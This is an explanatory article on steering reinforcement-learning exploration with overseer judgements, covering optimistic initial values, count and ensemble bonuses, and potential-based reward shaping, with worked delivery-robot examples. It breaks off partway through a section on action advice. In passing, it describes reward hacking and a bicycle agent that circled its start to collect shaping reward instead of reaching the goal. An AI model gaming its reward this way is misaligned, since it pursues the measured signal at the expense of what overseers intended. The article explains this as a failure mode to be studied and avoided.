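# Steering reinforcement learning exploration toward actions an overseer prefers

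## What is exploration in reinforcement learning, and what does it mean to steer it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody has to show it the right action, but from each reward the agent learns only about the action it took, so it has to try an action to find out how good it is. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn their value.

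Without guidance, an agent explores more or less at random. An overseer is a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose judgement of the agent's actions is used in training. Steering exploration means using that judgement to make the agent try some actions sooner and more often than others, which can work better than random exploration or much worse.

### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, starting each delivery in the lobby. It can leave the parcel at the front desk, which ends the delivery and earns a reward of 4, or cross the courtyard, which earns no reward. From the courtyard, it can ring the workshop bell and hand the parcel to the addressee for a reward of 10, or dump the parcel on a bench for a reward of 0.

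The lobby and the courtyard are states, and the things the robot can do in them are actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to always use the desk, and another is to cross the courtyard one time in three and ring the bell on arrival.

Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on therefore add up to a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. If γ is 0.9, the reward of 10 at the workshop is worth 9 from the lobby.

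A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, that follows from taking a given action in a given state. If the robot acts as well as it can afterwards, the true figures in the lobby are 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard. The best policy is therefore to cross and ring. The robot starts out knowing none of this, and one standard way for it to find out is Q-learning, which revises one Q-value after every step:

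Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the state that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and it is zero if the delivery has ended. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new estimate based on the latest step. The step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

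Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The Q-values are tied on the robot's first delivery, and it happens to use the desk, which raises the desk's Q-value from 0 to 2. Further desk deliveries raise it to 3, then 3.5, and so on toward 4.

### Choosing what to try

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. After one delivery, the greedy robot's estimates are 2 for the desk and 0 for the courtyard, so it never crosses the courtyard. A million deliveries later, its estimate for the courtyard is still 0, which is wrong by 9. The robot never corrects this error because each update changes only the Q-value of the action taken.

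A single crossing would not fix this either. The first time the robot crosses and rings the bell, the bell's Q-value rises from 0 to 5, but the courtyard's stays at 0 because the bell's Q-value was still 0 when the robot crossed. The second crossing raises the courtyard's Q-value to 2.25 and the third raises it to 4.5, which is finally higher than the desk's. Value moves back only one step per visit, so an agent has to repeat a low-valued action several times before its Q-value rises enough for the agent to prefer it.

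The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With a small probability ε the agent picks uniformly among all its actions, and otherwise it acts greedily. At ε = 0.1, a robot that favours the desk crosses the courtyard on 5% of deliveries, so three crossings take 60 deliveries on average. Once the robot has learned that the courtyard is better, it still uses the desk 5% of the time and loses 5 each time, so designers often shrink ε as training proceeds.

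Softmax choice grades the options instead of lumping the runners-up together:

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b in the state, and the temperature T controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With Q-values of 4 and 0, the robot crosses about 2% of the time at T = 1 and about 27% of the time at T = 4. Under this rule, the agent often tries actions that look slightly worse than the best one but rarely tries those that look much worse, even if they look that way only because it has never tried them properly.

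Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes. If the workshop is behind ten doors, and the robot flips a coin at each one to decide whether to go on or give up, it gets through all ten about once in a thousand deliveries. An overseer who knows where the workshop is can save the robot most of that time.

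### What an overseer can tell the agent

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies the many forms of human feedback used in training. The simplest is a label marking an action as right or wrong. If there are only two possible actions, the agent can infer the right one from a "wrong" label, but if there are ten, it still has to search among the other nine.

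A graded approval signal, such as a number from −2 to +2, holds more information, but it is harder for a person to give consistently, and it is not obvious what the number measures. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two well-known interpretations. TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer's approval, treats the signal as a sample of the action's value under the best policy. COACH, a later method, treats it as a sample of the advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average under its present policy. The difference matters if the robot now crosses the courtyard every time and the overseer stops applauding. This is what should happen if the signal measures advantage, because crossing is no longer an improvement on the robot's habits, but under TAMER's interpretation it means that crossing has become worse.

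An overseer can compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, which avoids the need to rate behaviour on a consistent scale. Kaufmann and colleagues judge this generally easier than rating, though each comparison provides little information, and a model trained on comparisons can attribute the overseer's preference to the wrong feature of the behaviour.

The overseer can also correct the action, either by taking control while the agent acts or by supplying a better version afterwards. This matters for exploration because a correction can introduce an action the agent has never tried, whereas a label, grade or comparison can only sort behaviour the agent has already produced. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists advice about actions and demonstrations beside evaluative feedback as ways for people to take part while an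 agent learns.

People are slow, and an agent may take millions of steps. Scoring each one by hand would exhaust the overseer and stall the agent while it waited. The usual way round this is a reward model, which is a model trained on a limited number of human judgements to predict how much people would approve of a behaviour. For comparisons, the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

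P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Each τ is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is the discounted sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to its steps. If the two totals are equal, the overseer is equally likely to prefer either trajectory. If one total is higher by 1, the probability that the overseer prefers that trajectory is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. The formula treats the overseer's choice as a softmax over the two totals at a temperature of 1. Engineers fit the reward model, usually a neural network, by adjusting its parameters to maximize the product of these probabilities over all the recorded answers.

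Suppose the overseer sees eight pairs, each with one desk delivery and one workshop delivery, and prefers the desk delivery in six. The best fit predicts that preference 75% of the time, which requires a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The comparisons fix only the gap of 1.1 between the two totals, so totals of 1.1 and 0 would fit just as well as 101.1 and 100. The gap measures how reliably the overseer picks the desk, which need not match how much the choice matters. If the overseer had picked the desk all eight times, a wider gap would always fit slightly better, and only some outside limit on the model would stop the gap from growing. The comparisons also don't show which step of the delivery earned the preference. Engineers fit the reward model to predict comparisons and then use it to train an agent, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a model that predicts well may still lead to a poor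 policy.

### Guiding the search or changing the goal

Suppose the robot's overseer likes the front desk. Desk deliveries look tidy, and the overseer has never visited the workshop.

One way to act on this opinion is to change the reward. If the overseer adds 6 for every desk delivery, the desk's true value rises from 4 to 10, above the courtyard's 9, so the best policy changes. More exploration will only make the robot more certain that the desk is better, because under the new rewards it is. The desk overtakes the courtyard only when the bonus exceeds 5. With a fitted reward model, the outcome can depend on an arbitrary weight the designer chooses. Multiplying the gap of 1.1 by 4 before adding it to the task's reward leaves the courtyard ahead, while multiplying it by 5 puts the desk ahead.

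The other way is to leave the rewards alone and add 6 to the desk's score only when the robot chooses where to go. The robot still goes to the desk, since 4 plus 6 is more than 9, and an onlooker could not tell it from a robot trained on the bonus. But its Q-values still settle at 4 and 9, as long as it occasionally crosses the courtyard at random. Once the overseer removes the bias, the robot therefore crosses the courtyard on its next delivery. A robot trained on the bonus would have to relearn its values from new experience, which it cannot do if training has ended.

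This distinction matters because a bias that affects only which actions the agent tries can fade as the agent gains experience, while a bias in its rewards can change which policy is best.

The effect of steering does not always fade, though. Retzlaff and colleagues mention that an expert may disallow certain actions to help an agent learn faster. If the overseer forbids the robot from ever entering the courtyard, the rewards are unchanged and crossing is still the best policy, but the robot, like the greedy one, will never find that out.

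The learning rule also matters. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. On-policy methods instead estimate the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its biases. If the overseer's nudges lead the robot to dump 60% of its courtyard parcels on the bench, an on-policy method values the crossing at 0.9 × 0.4 × 10, or 3.6, so the desk has the higher value even though no one changed the rewards. Conversely, adding shaping rewards designed to cancel out over a whole trajectory leaves the best policy unchanged.

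In the cases so far, the task has had its own rewards and the overseer has only helped. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish this from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the overseer's judgement defines the task. The agent has no separate task reward to discover, so putting the judgement into the reward is how the goal is specified. Steering can still change which behaviour the agent produces, and therefore which behaviour the overseer judges. The danger of a misplaced bonus remains as error in the reward model. This error can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent obtains high measured reward through behaviour the overseer did not intend.

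A bias can enter exploration at several points. The overseer can raise the initial value estimates of favoured actions so that a greedy agent tries them first; optimistic initialisation raises the estimates of every untried action. The overseer can also add reward for favoured actions or for states on the way to the goal. Alternatively, the overseer's score can affect only the choice of action and leave the rewards unchanged, as it did for the robot. A language model's starting policy, the reference policy, makes some answers common and others extremely rare before the first reward arrives. Whoever selects the data decides which of the agent's attempts the overseer sees and which the agent learns from.

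## How do initial value estimates decide which actions an agent tries first?

A greedy agent starts with Q-values set by its designer and first takes the action with the highest initial value. Sometimes it never tries another. An overseer can therefore steer the agent toward a preferred action by raising that action's initial value, without changing the rewards. How long the effect lasts depends on how fast that initial value fades and on the initial values of the other actions.

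### How a starting value fades

Take a task with a single state, in which each action pays a fixed reward r and ends the attempt. There is no later reward to estimate, so the Q-learning update reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). Subtracting r from both sides shows that each try multiplies the error by 1 − α:

new Q − r = (1 − α)(old Q − r)

After n tries from a starting value of Q₀, the estimate is therefore

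Qₙ = r + (1 − α)ⁿ (Q₀ − r)

If the action gives a reward of 0.5, the starting value is 2 and the step size α is 0.5, the estimate falls to 1.25, then 0.875, then 0.6875, and continues toward 0.5. Each try halves the error. At α = 0.1, halving the error takes six or seven tries.

The n in the formula counts tries of this one action, so an untried action keeps its starting value.

The starting error fades in the same way in longer tasks. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Lim and DeJong proved bounds on the error after n updates at a constant α, in which the starting error is again multiplied by (1 − α)ⁿ. The bounds add one term for chance variation in what happens after the action and another for errors in the value estimates for the states it leads to.

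### Optimism about everything, or about one thing

Now give the agent two actions. A pays 0.5 and B pays 1, the agent is greedy, α is 0.5, and ties go to A. The starting values alone determine what happens:

| Start of A | Start of B | First five actions | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, A, A, A, A | A |
| 2 | 2 | A, B, B, A, B | B |
| 0 | 2 | B, B, B, B, B | B |
| 2 | 0 | A, A, A, A, A | A |
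| 2 | 1.5 | A, B, A, B, B | B |

With both estimates starting at 0, the first try raises A's estimate to 0.25, and the agent keeps choosing A because B's estimate stays at 0. This is a pessimistic start, because 0 is below the reward for either action. The agent would have settled on B if it had tried B first, so the result depends entirely on tie-breaking.

Starting both estimates at 2 is optimistic initialisation. Each try now lowers the estimate of the action tried, which makes the other action look better. The agent switches between the actions until A's estimate drops to 0.875, lower than B's estimate will ever fall. The search is broad because the agent tries every action, and nobody has to know beforehand which is better. The agent tries A twice, each time earning 0.5 less than B would have earned.

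An overseer who rightly favours B can avoid those two tries by starting B at 2 and A at 0. B's estimate falls toward 1 and never gets near 0, so the agent takes B from the first step on. It never learns A's reward, which does no harm here. But if the overseer wrongly favours A and swaps the starting values, A's estimate falls toward 0.5, B's stays at 0, and the agent never tries B.

The overseer in the last row also prefers A, but the agent recovers after trying A twice. The first try lowers A's estimate from 2 to 1.25, below B's 1.5, so the agent tries B next. That lowers B's estimate to 1.25 as well. The tie goes to A, whose estimate then drops to 0.875, and the agent takes B from then on.

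The last two rows differ in whether B's starting value is above 0.5, A's true value. If A starts ahead, its estimate approaches 0.5 but never goes below it, so the agent tries B only if B starts above 0.5. B's own true value doesn't affect this. A starting value of 0.6 is pessimistic for B, which pays 1, but the agent still tries B after taking A four times. At 0.51 it takes A eight times first, and at 0.5 it never tries B.

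The size of A's head start matters much less. With B starting at 1.5, raising A's starting value from 2 to 100 means the agent needs seven tries of A, rather than one, before it first tries B. The agent can quickly overcome even a large initial bias toward an action if the alternatives start high enough, but a small bias can be permanent if they don't.

One compromise is to start the estimates for all actions above the highest possible reward, with those for the favoured actions slightly higher still. If B starts at 2.5 and A at 2, the agent tries B first but still takes A twice before settling. This makes the agent somewhat slower to settle when the overseer has favoured the best action, but helps protect against missing a better one when the overseer is wrong.

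### What random tries change

Epsilon-greedy choice keeps the agent from getting stuck permanently in this example. At ε = 0.1, the agent takes the less favoured of two actions 5% of the time. If A starts at 2 and B at 0, as in the case where the greedy agent got stuck, the agent first tries B after 20 steps on average. That raises B's estimate to 0.5, still just under A's. The second try comes after 40 steps on average and raises the estimate to 0.75, which is usually enough for the agent to switch, so the overseer's mistake delays the agent by about 40 steps.

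The random tries of A that follow lower the agent's reward by an average of 0.025 per step, and the loss is the same if the overseer was right all along. These tries also give the agent a reasonable estimate of A's value, which matters if the rewards later change.

One random step is enough here because B gives its reward immediately. When a reward takes many steps to reach, epsilon-greedy exploration around a bad habit can be far worse than choosing at random. Suppose the robot whose workshop is behind ten doors gets a small reward for giving up at any door, and has learned to prefer giving up. At ε = 0.1 it goes through each door 5% of the time, so it gets through all ten about once in ten trillion deliveries, compared with about once in a thousand for the robot that flipped coins.

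### Searching for a distant goal

Starting values matter most when the agent must find a reward before learning from it. In the early 1990s, researchers had concluded that an uninformed agent could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task, even in a deterministic environment. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the starting values or the rewards makes the number of steps polynomial.

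*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes the case where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and every Q-value starts at 0. Until the agent first reaches the goal, each update combines a reward of 0 with a next value of 0, so the Q-values stay at 0 and don't reflect which actions the agent has tried. If the agent breaks ties randomly, its actions are random until it reaches the goal.

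Random exploration can be very slow. In a corridor where each door offers two choices, one leading onward and the other back to the start, an agent choosing at random needs 2,046 choices on average to get through ten doors and about 2.1 million to get through twenty. Each extra door roughly doubles the number of choices needed.

Suppose nothing in the environment is random, so a step size of 1 is safe, and every Q-value starts at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first time the agent tries an action that doesn't reach the goal, that action's estimate falls to 0.9. An untried action in the same state still has an estimate of 1, so the agent chooses it on its next visit. Koenig proved that the number of steps such an agent needs to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

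Giving the agent a reward of -1 for every action and starting the Q-values at 0 gives the same bound. Zero is optimistic here because every actual total is negative. Whether a starting value is optimistic therefore depends on the rewards available. Designers who use potential-based shaping, a common kind of shaping reward, face the same choice, because Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as changing the starting values.

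Cubic time is still slow, but an agent that doesn't know what its actions do cannot improve on it in general. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, constructed a task in which the agent may try every action that leads backward before the one that leads forward, and must walk all the way up again after each backward move. With n states, any uninformed search can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. Remembering a map helps in some other tasks, including one with 101 states. For that task, their formulas give at least 62,475 steps in the worst case for the plain optimistic agent, and at most 3,974 for an agent that uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action.

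An overseer who knows the way can do much better by starting the right action in every state at 1 and all others at 0. The greedy agent then walks straight to the goal, in at most 99 steps for 100 states. But if the overseer mistakenly favours an action that leaves the agent where it is, that action's value drops to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, but never reaches 0, where the alternatives start, so the agent stays there forever. As in the two-action example, the alternatives have to start above the favoured action's true value, which is 0. Starting them at 0.1 would free the agent after 22 steps.

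### When rewards are noisy

The cubic bound applies to tasks where an action always has the same effect. If outcomes vary, an optimistic start is not enough, because bad luck can push a good action's estimate below its true value.

In the two-action example, suppose B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is still 1, and both estimates start at 2. The agent tries A, and A's estimate falls to 1.25. It tries B, gets 0, and B's estimate falls to 1. It tries A again, which lowers A's estimate to 0.875, and then returns to B. If B gives 0 again, which happens one time in four, its estimate falls to 0.5. A's estimate will never be that low, so the agent abandons the better action after two tries, a failure researchers call sticking.

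Smaller step sizes make underestimates less likely. Lim and DeJong derived a step size at which, after any given update, optimistic Q-learning has only a small chance of underestimating a value by more than a chosen margin. For the noisy version of B, limiting the chance of an underestimate larger than 0.25 to 1% requires an α of about 0.006. At that rate, the agent needs about 117 tries of an action to halve its starting error, compared with one try at α = 0.5. The guarantee also applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one such underestimate grows with the length of training.

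Their experiments show that optimistic starting values can help or hurt learning, depending on the task. In one task, the agent starts between two goals, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 1. The better goal is harder to reach because only one action makes progress toward it. Agents with pessimistic starting values and ε = 0.1 quickly settled on the worse goal and took an extremely long time to leave it, while agents that acted purely at random learned faster. Optimistic agents did best, by a margin that grew exponentially with the number of states. In another task, which had only the good goal, agents with low but nonzero starting values beat the optimistic ones, because the optimistic values started further from the true values and took more updates to correct.

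Setting starting values higher than necessary therefore wastes time, and recent work on agents that store their estimates in a table still finds gains from lowering them. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies an earlier algorithm, RandomizedQ, which set its starting values at twice the highest total the agent could still earn. The mathematical guarantee on RandomizedQ's performance required these higher values. *ReversedQ* halves them to match the highest possible total, and describes the effect of this minor change as big. The effect could be big because, by the decay formula, halving the starting error saves one try per action at α = 0.5 but 69 tries at α = 0.01.

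### Why neural networks lose their optimism

All of this assumes that the agent keeps a separate number for each action in each state. In a large task this isn't possible, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The network uses the same parameters for many states and actions, so an update after one action changes the estimates of others, including those the agent has never tried.

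Suppose each network update that lowers A's estimate also lowers B's by half as much, and that A starts at 2 and B at 1.2. An agent that stores its estimates in a table would try B after trying A twice. In the network, A's estimate falls by nearly 1.5, to about its true value of 0.5, while B's falls by nearly 0.75, to about 0.45. B's estimate stays below A's throughout, so the agent never tries B. For the agent to try B, B's estimate would have to start above 1.25, compared with 0.5 in a table.

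A real network is harder to plan for because nobody knows how far, or in which direction, each update will move the other estimates. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* with ten small networks, setting their final layers so that the initial outputs were high. After training on a few data points, the networks gave very different outputs everywhere else, and those outputs did not reliably stay high. Engineers also usually start networks with outputs near 0, which is pessimistic in any task whose rewards are never negative.

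A popular alternative was to add a bonus to the reward for rarely visited states and actions. But the agent receives that bonus only after taking an action. The bonus can encourage it to repeat that action, but the estimate for an untried action still depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Moving the optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' solution was to let the network start low and add the optimism separately. Their method, OPIQ (Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning), uses the score

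Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how quickly the bonus fades. An untried action always gets the full bonus C, however much the network has changed.

In the two-action case that trapped the greedy agent, the initial estimates are 2 for A and 0 for B. If C and M are both 2, the scores start at 4 for A and 2 for B. Trying A once lowers its estimate to 1.25 and its bonus to 0.5, for a score of 1.75, so the agent tries B on its second step. After two more tries of A, it settles on B. B's initial score still has to exceed A's true value for the agent to reach B, but that score is now B's estimate plus C, and the designer can choose a C that is large enough.

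OPIQ uses the higher scores to update estimates as well as to choose actions. If the robot has reached the courtyard but never rung the bell, the bonus for ringing it raises the estimated value of crossing, so the robot has a reason to return and finish exploring.

Rashid and colleagues compared OPIQ with versions of DQN, a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on three tasks with rare rewards. In a chain of 100 states, a DQN with count-based bonuses added to its rewards could not reliably find the goal. Raising the network's initial output helped a good deal. Subtracting a constant from every reward, which made an initial estimate of 0 optimistic, did not help, and every agent trained this way ended up with a smaller reward at the near end of the chain.

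In a maze that the agent saw as an image, the higher starting output made very little difference, and OPIQ was the only one of the main methods to find the goal. The DQN with reward bonuses failed, while a reduced OPIQ succeeded. They differed only in that the reduced OPIQ also added the bonus when choosing actions, so this addition was what got the agent to the goal. Removing the count-based reward hurt OPIQ considerably in the maze, even though in theory this reward is needed only when outcomes are random.

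The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that researchers use it as a benchmark for exploration. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the other methods, in a quarter of the usual training time. This result comes from only four training runs. It also depends on a way of counting that worked for this game, in which the researchers shrank each screen image and counted how often the result recurred. An agent that almost never sees the same thing twice would need another measure of familiarity, and using such bonuses to train language models raises the same difficulty.

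### Optimism without counting

More recent work uses prediction errors to create optimism. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that most researchers still use simple methods such as epsilon-greedy, possibly because the alternatives are awkward to add to an existing agent. Their method, VBE, leaves the agent's Q-values unchanged and adds a bonus b(s, a) only when the agent chooses an action.

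To compute the bonus, VBE creates several random functions, each of which assigns an arbitrary number to every state and action. It trains a network to predict each function's numbers, and the bonus is the largest prediction error among the networks. For actions unlike anything the agent has tried, at least one network is likely to be far off, so the bonus is high before the first visit. With enough networks and a large enough bonus scale, the starting values are optimistic with high probability.

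The networks could learn the random numbers directly, but their errors would then probably shrink too fast, and each would reflect only how familiar the action itself was. VBE instead trains them in the way an agent learns Q-values, on an invented reward:

f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the next action under the policy the agent is learning. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a trajectory, each subtracted term cancels against the next one added, leaving only f(s, a). The correct prediction is therefore known, and the error can in principle fall to zero. Because each prediction also depends on the prediction for the next state, an action gets a higher bonus if it leads somewhere unfamiliar. The agent updates one of these networks per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

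Wahab and colleagues report that VBE outperformed three established exploration methods, two of which add their bonuses to the reward, on several classic test problems. Their Atari experiments showed that it can run at a larger scale. They acknowledge that the errors may not vanish in practice, because this kind of training can stall or diverge with neural networks. An agent whose bonus never fades would keep choosing actions for their novelty after it had learned which ones were best.

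Another approach keeps epsilon-greedy and changes only how it chooses exploratory actions. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains separate networks to give optimistic estimates, and agents sample exploratory actions according to those estimates instead of uniformly. In the two-action example with ε = 0.1, suppose the estimates led an agent stuck on A to pick B on 80% of its exploratory steps. It would then try B on 8% of all steps instead of 5%. If the estimates wrongly favoured A to the same degree, it would try B on 2% of all steps, and two tries of B would take 100 steps on average instead of 40.

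## Can extra reward guide exploration without changing the best policy?

Extra reward can guide exploration without changing the best policy if the agent later loses whatever extra reward it gained. Otherwise, the agent may collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward (extra reward meant to guide learning) for riding toward the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and lost none on the way back.

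Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes this result and reduces the problem to four states in a row. Each move earns −1, except that moving right from the last state reaches a goal and earns 100. If every move right except the one that reaches the goal earns an extra 3, a step right followed by a step left earns a total of 1 instead of −2. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this until it has collected more than the goal's reward.

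The delivery robot would have the same problem if it could walk back from the courtyard to the lobby. Suppose the overseer adds a reward of 3 every time the robot enters the courtyard. With a discount factor of 0.9, crossing and ringing the bell is worth 3 + 9, or 12, but walking back and forth forever is worth 15.8. With any bonus above about 2.1, the best policy under the new rewards never delivers a parcel.

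### How repayment protects the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this with a potential function, which gives each state s a score Φ(s). The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the courtyard's potential is 3 and the lobby's is 0, the robot receives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for entering the courtyard. Walking back gives a reward of −3, which is worth −2.7 from the lobby because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. If the robot rings the bell instead, it receives 10 − 3 = 7, so crossing and ringing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as without shaping.

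The same cancellation happens on any trajectory. Written out, the discounted shaping rewards over T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent never stops, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and the first part vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can remove the first part by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect the state it starts in. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Guidance that leaves the best policy of the original task unchanged is said to have policy invariance. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, this property holds whatever the transition probabilities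 are, so the overseer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

The true Q-values shift in the same way:

shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

If the lobby's potential is 5, the robot's true values there fall from 4 and 9 to −1 and 4, so crossing the courtyard is still better by 5.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers it too strong to say that cycles earn no shaping reward, as people sometimes summarise this. If the courtyard's potential is −3 and the lobby's is 0, a robot that starts in the courtyard earns 3 for leaving and loses 2.7 when it returns, for a discounted net gain of 0.57. But every policy that starts in the courtyard collects discounted shaping rewards that total exactly 3. A robot that rings the bell immediately gets all 3 at once, while one that walks a lap first gets 0.57 from the lap and 2.43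 from ringing afterwards, so the lap only delays part of the reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any change that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular environment. Adding 1 whenever the robot enters the courtyard is not potential-based, but crossing and ringing remains the best policy. If the workshop reward were only 4, however, the original best policy would be to use the desk, and the same bonus would make it best to walk back and forth forever. Using such a bonus safely therefore requires some knowledge of the task, which is often what the agent is meant to learn.

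### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation fails if episodes end in states with different potentials. Suppose the overseer gives a finished desk delivery a potential of 6 and every other state 0. Using the desk now earns 4 + 0.9 × 6, or 9.4, which is more than the 9 from crossing, and the episode ends before a later step can subtract the bonus. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that such potentials can change what the agent learns. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. When the potential is learned, the designer has to impose this explicitly.

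Training runs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has finished. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the state where the episode stops also needs a potential of zero.

Some designers knowingly give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that reward only reaching the goal. With terminal potentials of zero, the shaping rewards cancel within each failed episode, so an attempt that stopped just short of the goal gets the same return as one that made no progress. The paper's method leaves terminal potentials above zero, so that ending closer to the goal earns a higher return. This continues to guide exploration, but the agent may learn a different best policy.

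### Why shaping is the same as changing the starting values

Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values by comparing two Q-learning agents that store their Q-values in a table. One starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards in addition to the task's rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task's rewards. If both have the same experiences, the unshaped agent's estimates are always exactly Φ(s) higher.

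The proof follows a single update. Suppose the estimates still differ by Φ in every state, as they do at the start. Both agents take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′. The error that the shaped agent corrects is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors become identical. Both agents multiply the error by the same step size and add it to the same entry, so the estimates still differ by Φ afterwards. The same argument applies to every later update.

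This shows that the agents learn the same things from the same experiences. For them to have the same experiences, they must choose actions in the same way. They do if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in that state leaves the differences unchanged. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax choice meet this condition. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values would not. With values of 1 and 3, it would pick the better action 75% of the time. If Φ(s) were 6, the values would be 7 and 9, and that would fall to 56%.

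The equivalence also explains a weakness of shaping. A state's potential raises the values of all its actions equally, so it doesn't affect which one the agent tries first. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the overseer gives the courtyard a potential of 3 and the lobby 0 to attract a greedy robot to the courtyard. If the robot tries the desk first, it keeps using the desk, just as it did without shaping, and never receives the shaping reward of 2.7 for going to the courtyard.

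Raising the lobby's potential to 9 solves the problem. Using the desk now earns 4 − 9, or −5, which lowers the desk's Q-value to −2.5, so the robot tries the courtyard next. This is equivalent to starting both lobby actions at 9 instead of 0. The robot crosses because these starting values are optimistic, even though the courtyard is no more attractive than before.

Wiewiora concluded that designers who use tables should set the starting values instead of changing the rewards. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that shaping and starting values are equivalent for neural networks, where one update changes many estimates. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential. A potential that changes during training can still preserve the best policy, but no choice of starting values reproduces its effect.

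### Giving advice about actions

A score for each state can't express all of an overseer's advice. Suppose the overseer wants the robot to ring the bell in the courtyard instead of dumping the parcel on the bench. Both actions end the delivery, so both lead to a state with a potential of zero and get the same shaping reward. Even when two actions lead to different states, an overseer may know which action is right without knowing which state it leads to.

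Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore defined potentials over pairs of states and actions. They developed two ways to turn these potentials into rewards. In look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the next action the agent uses in its update. In Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, a′ is the action the agent takes next. In Q-learning, it is the action that currently looks best once the advice is included.

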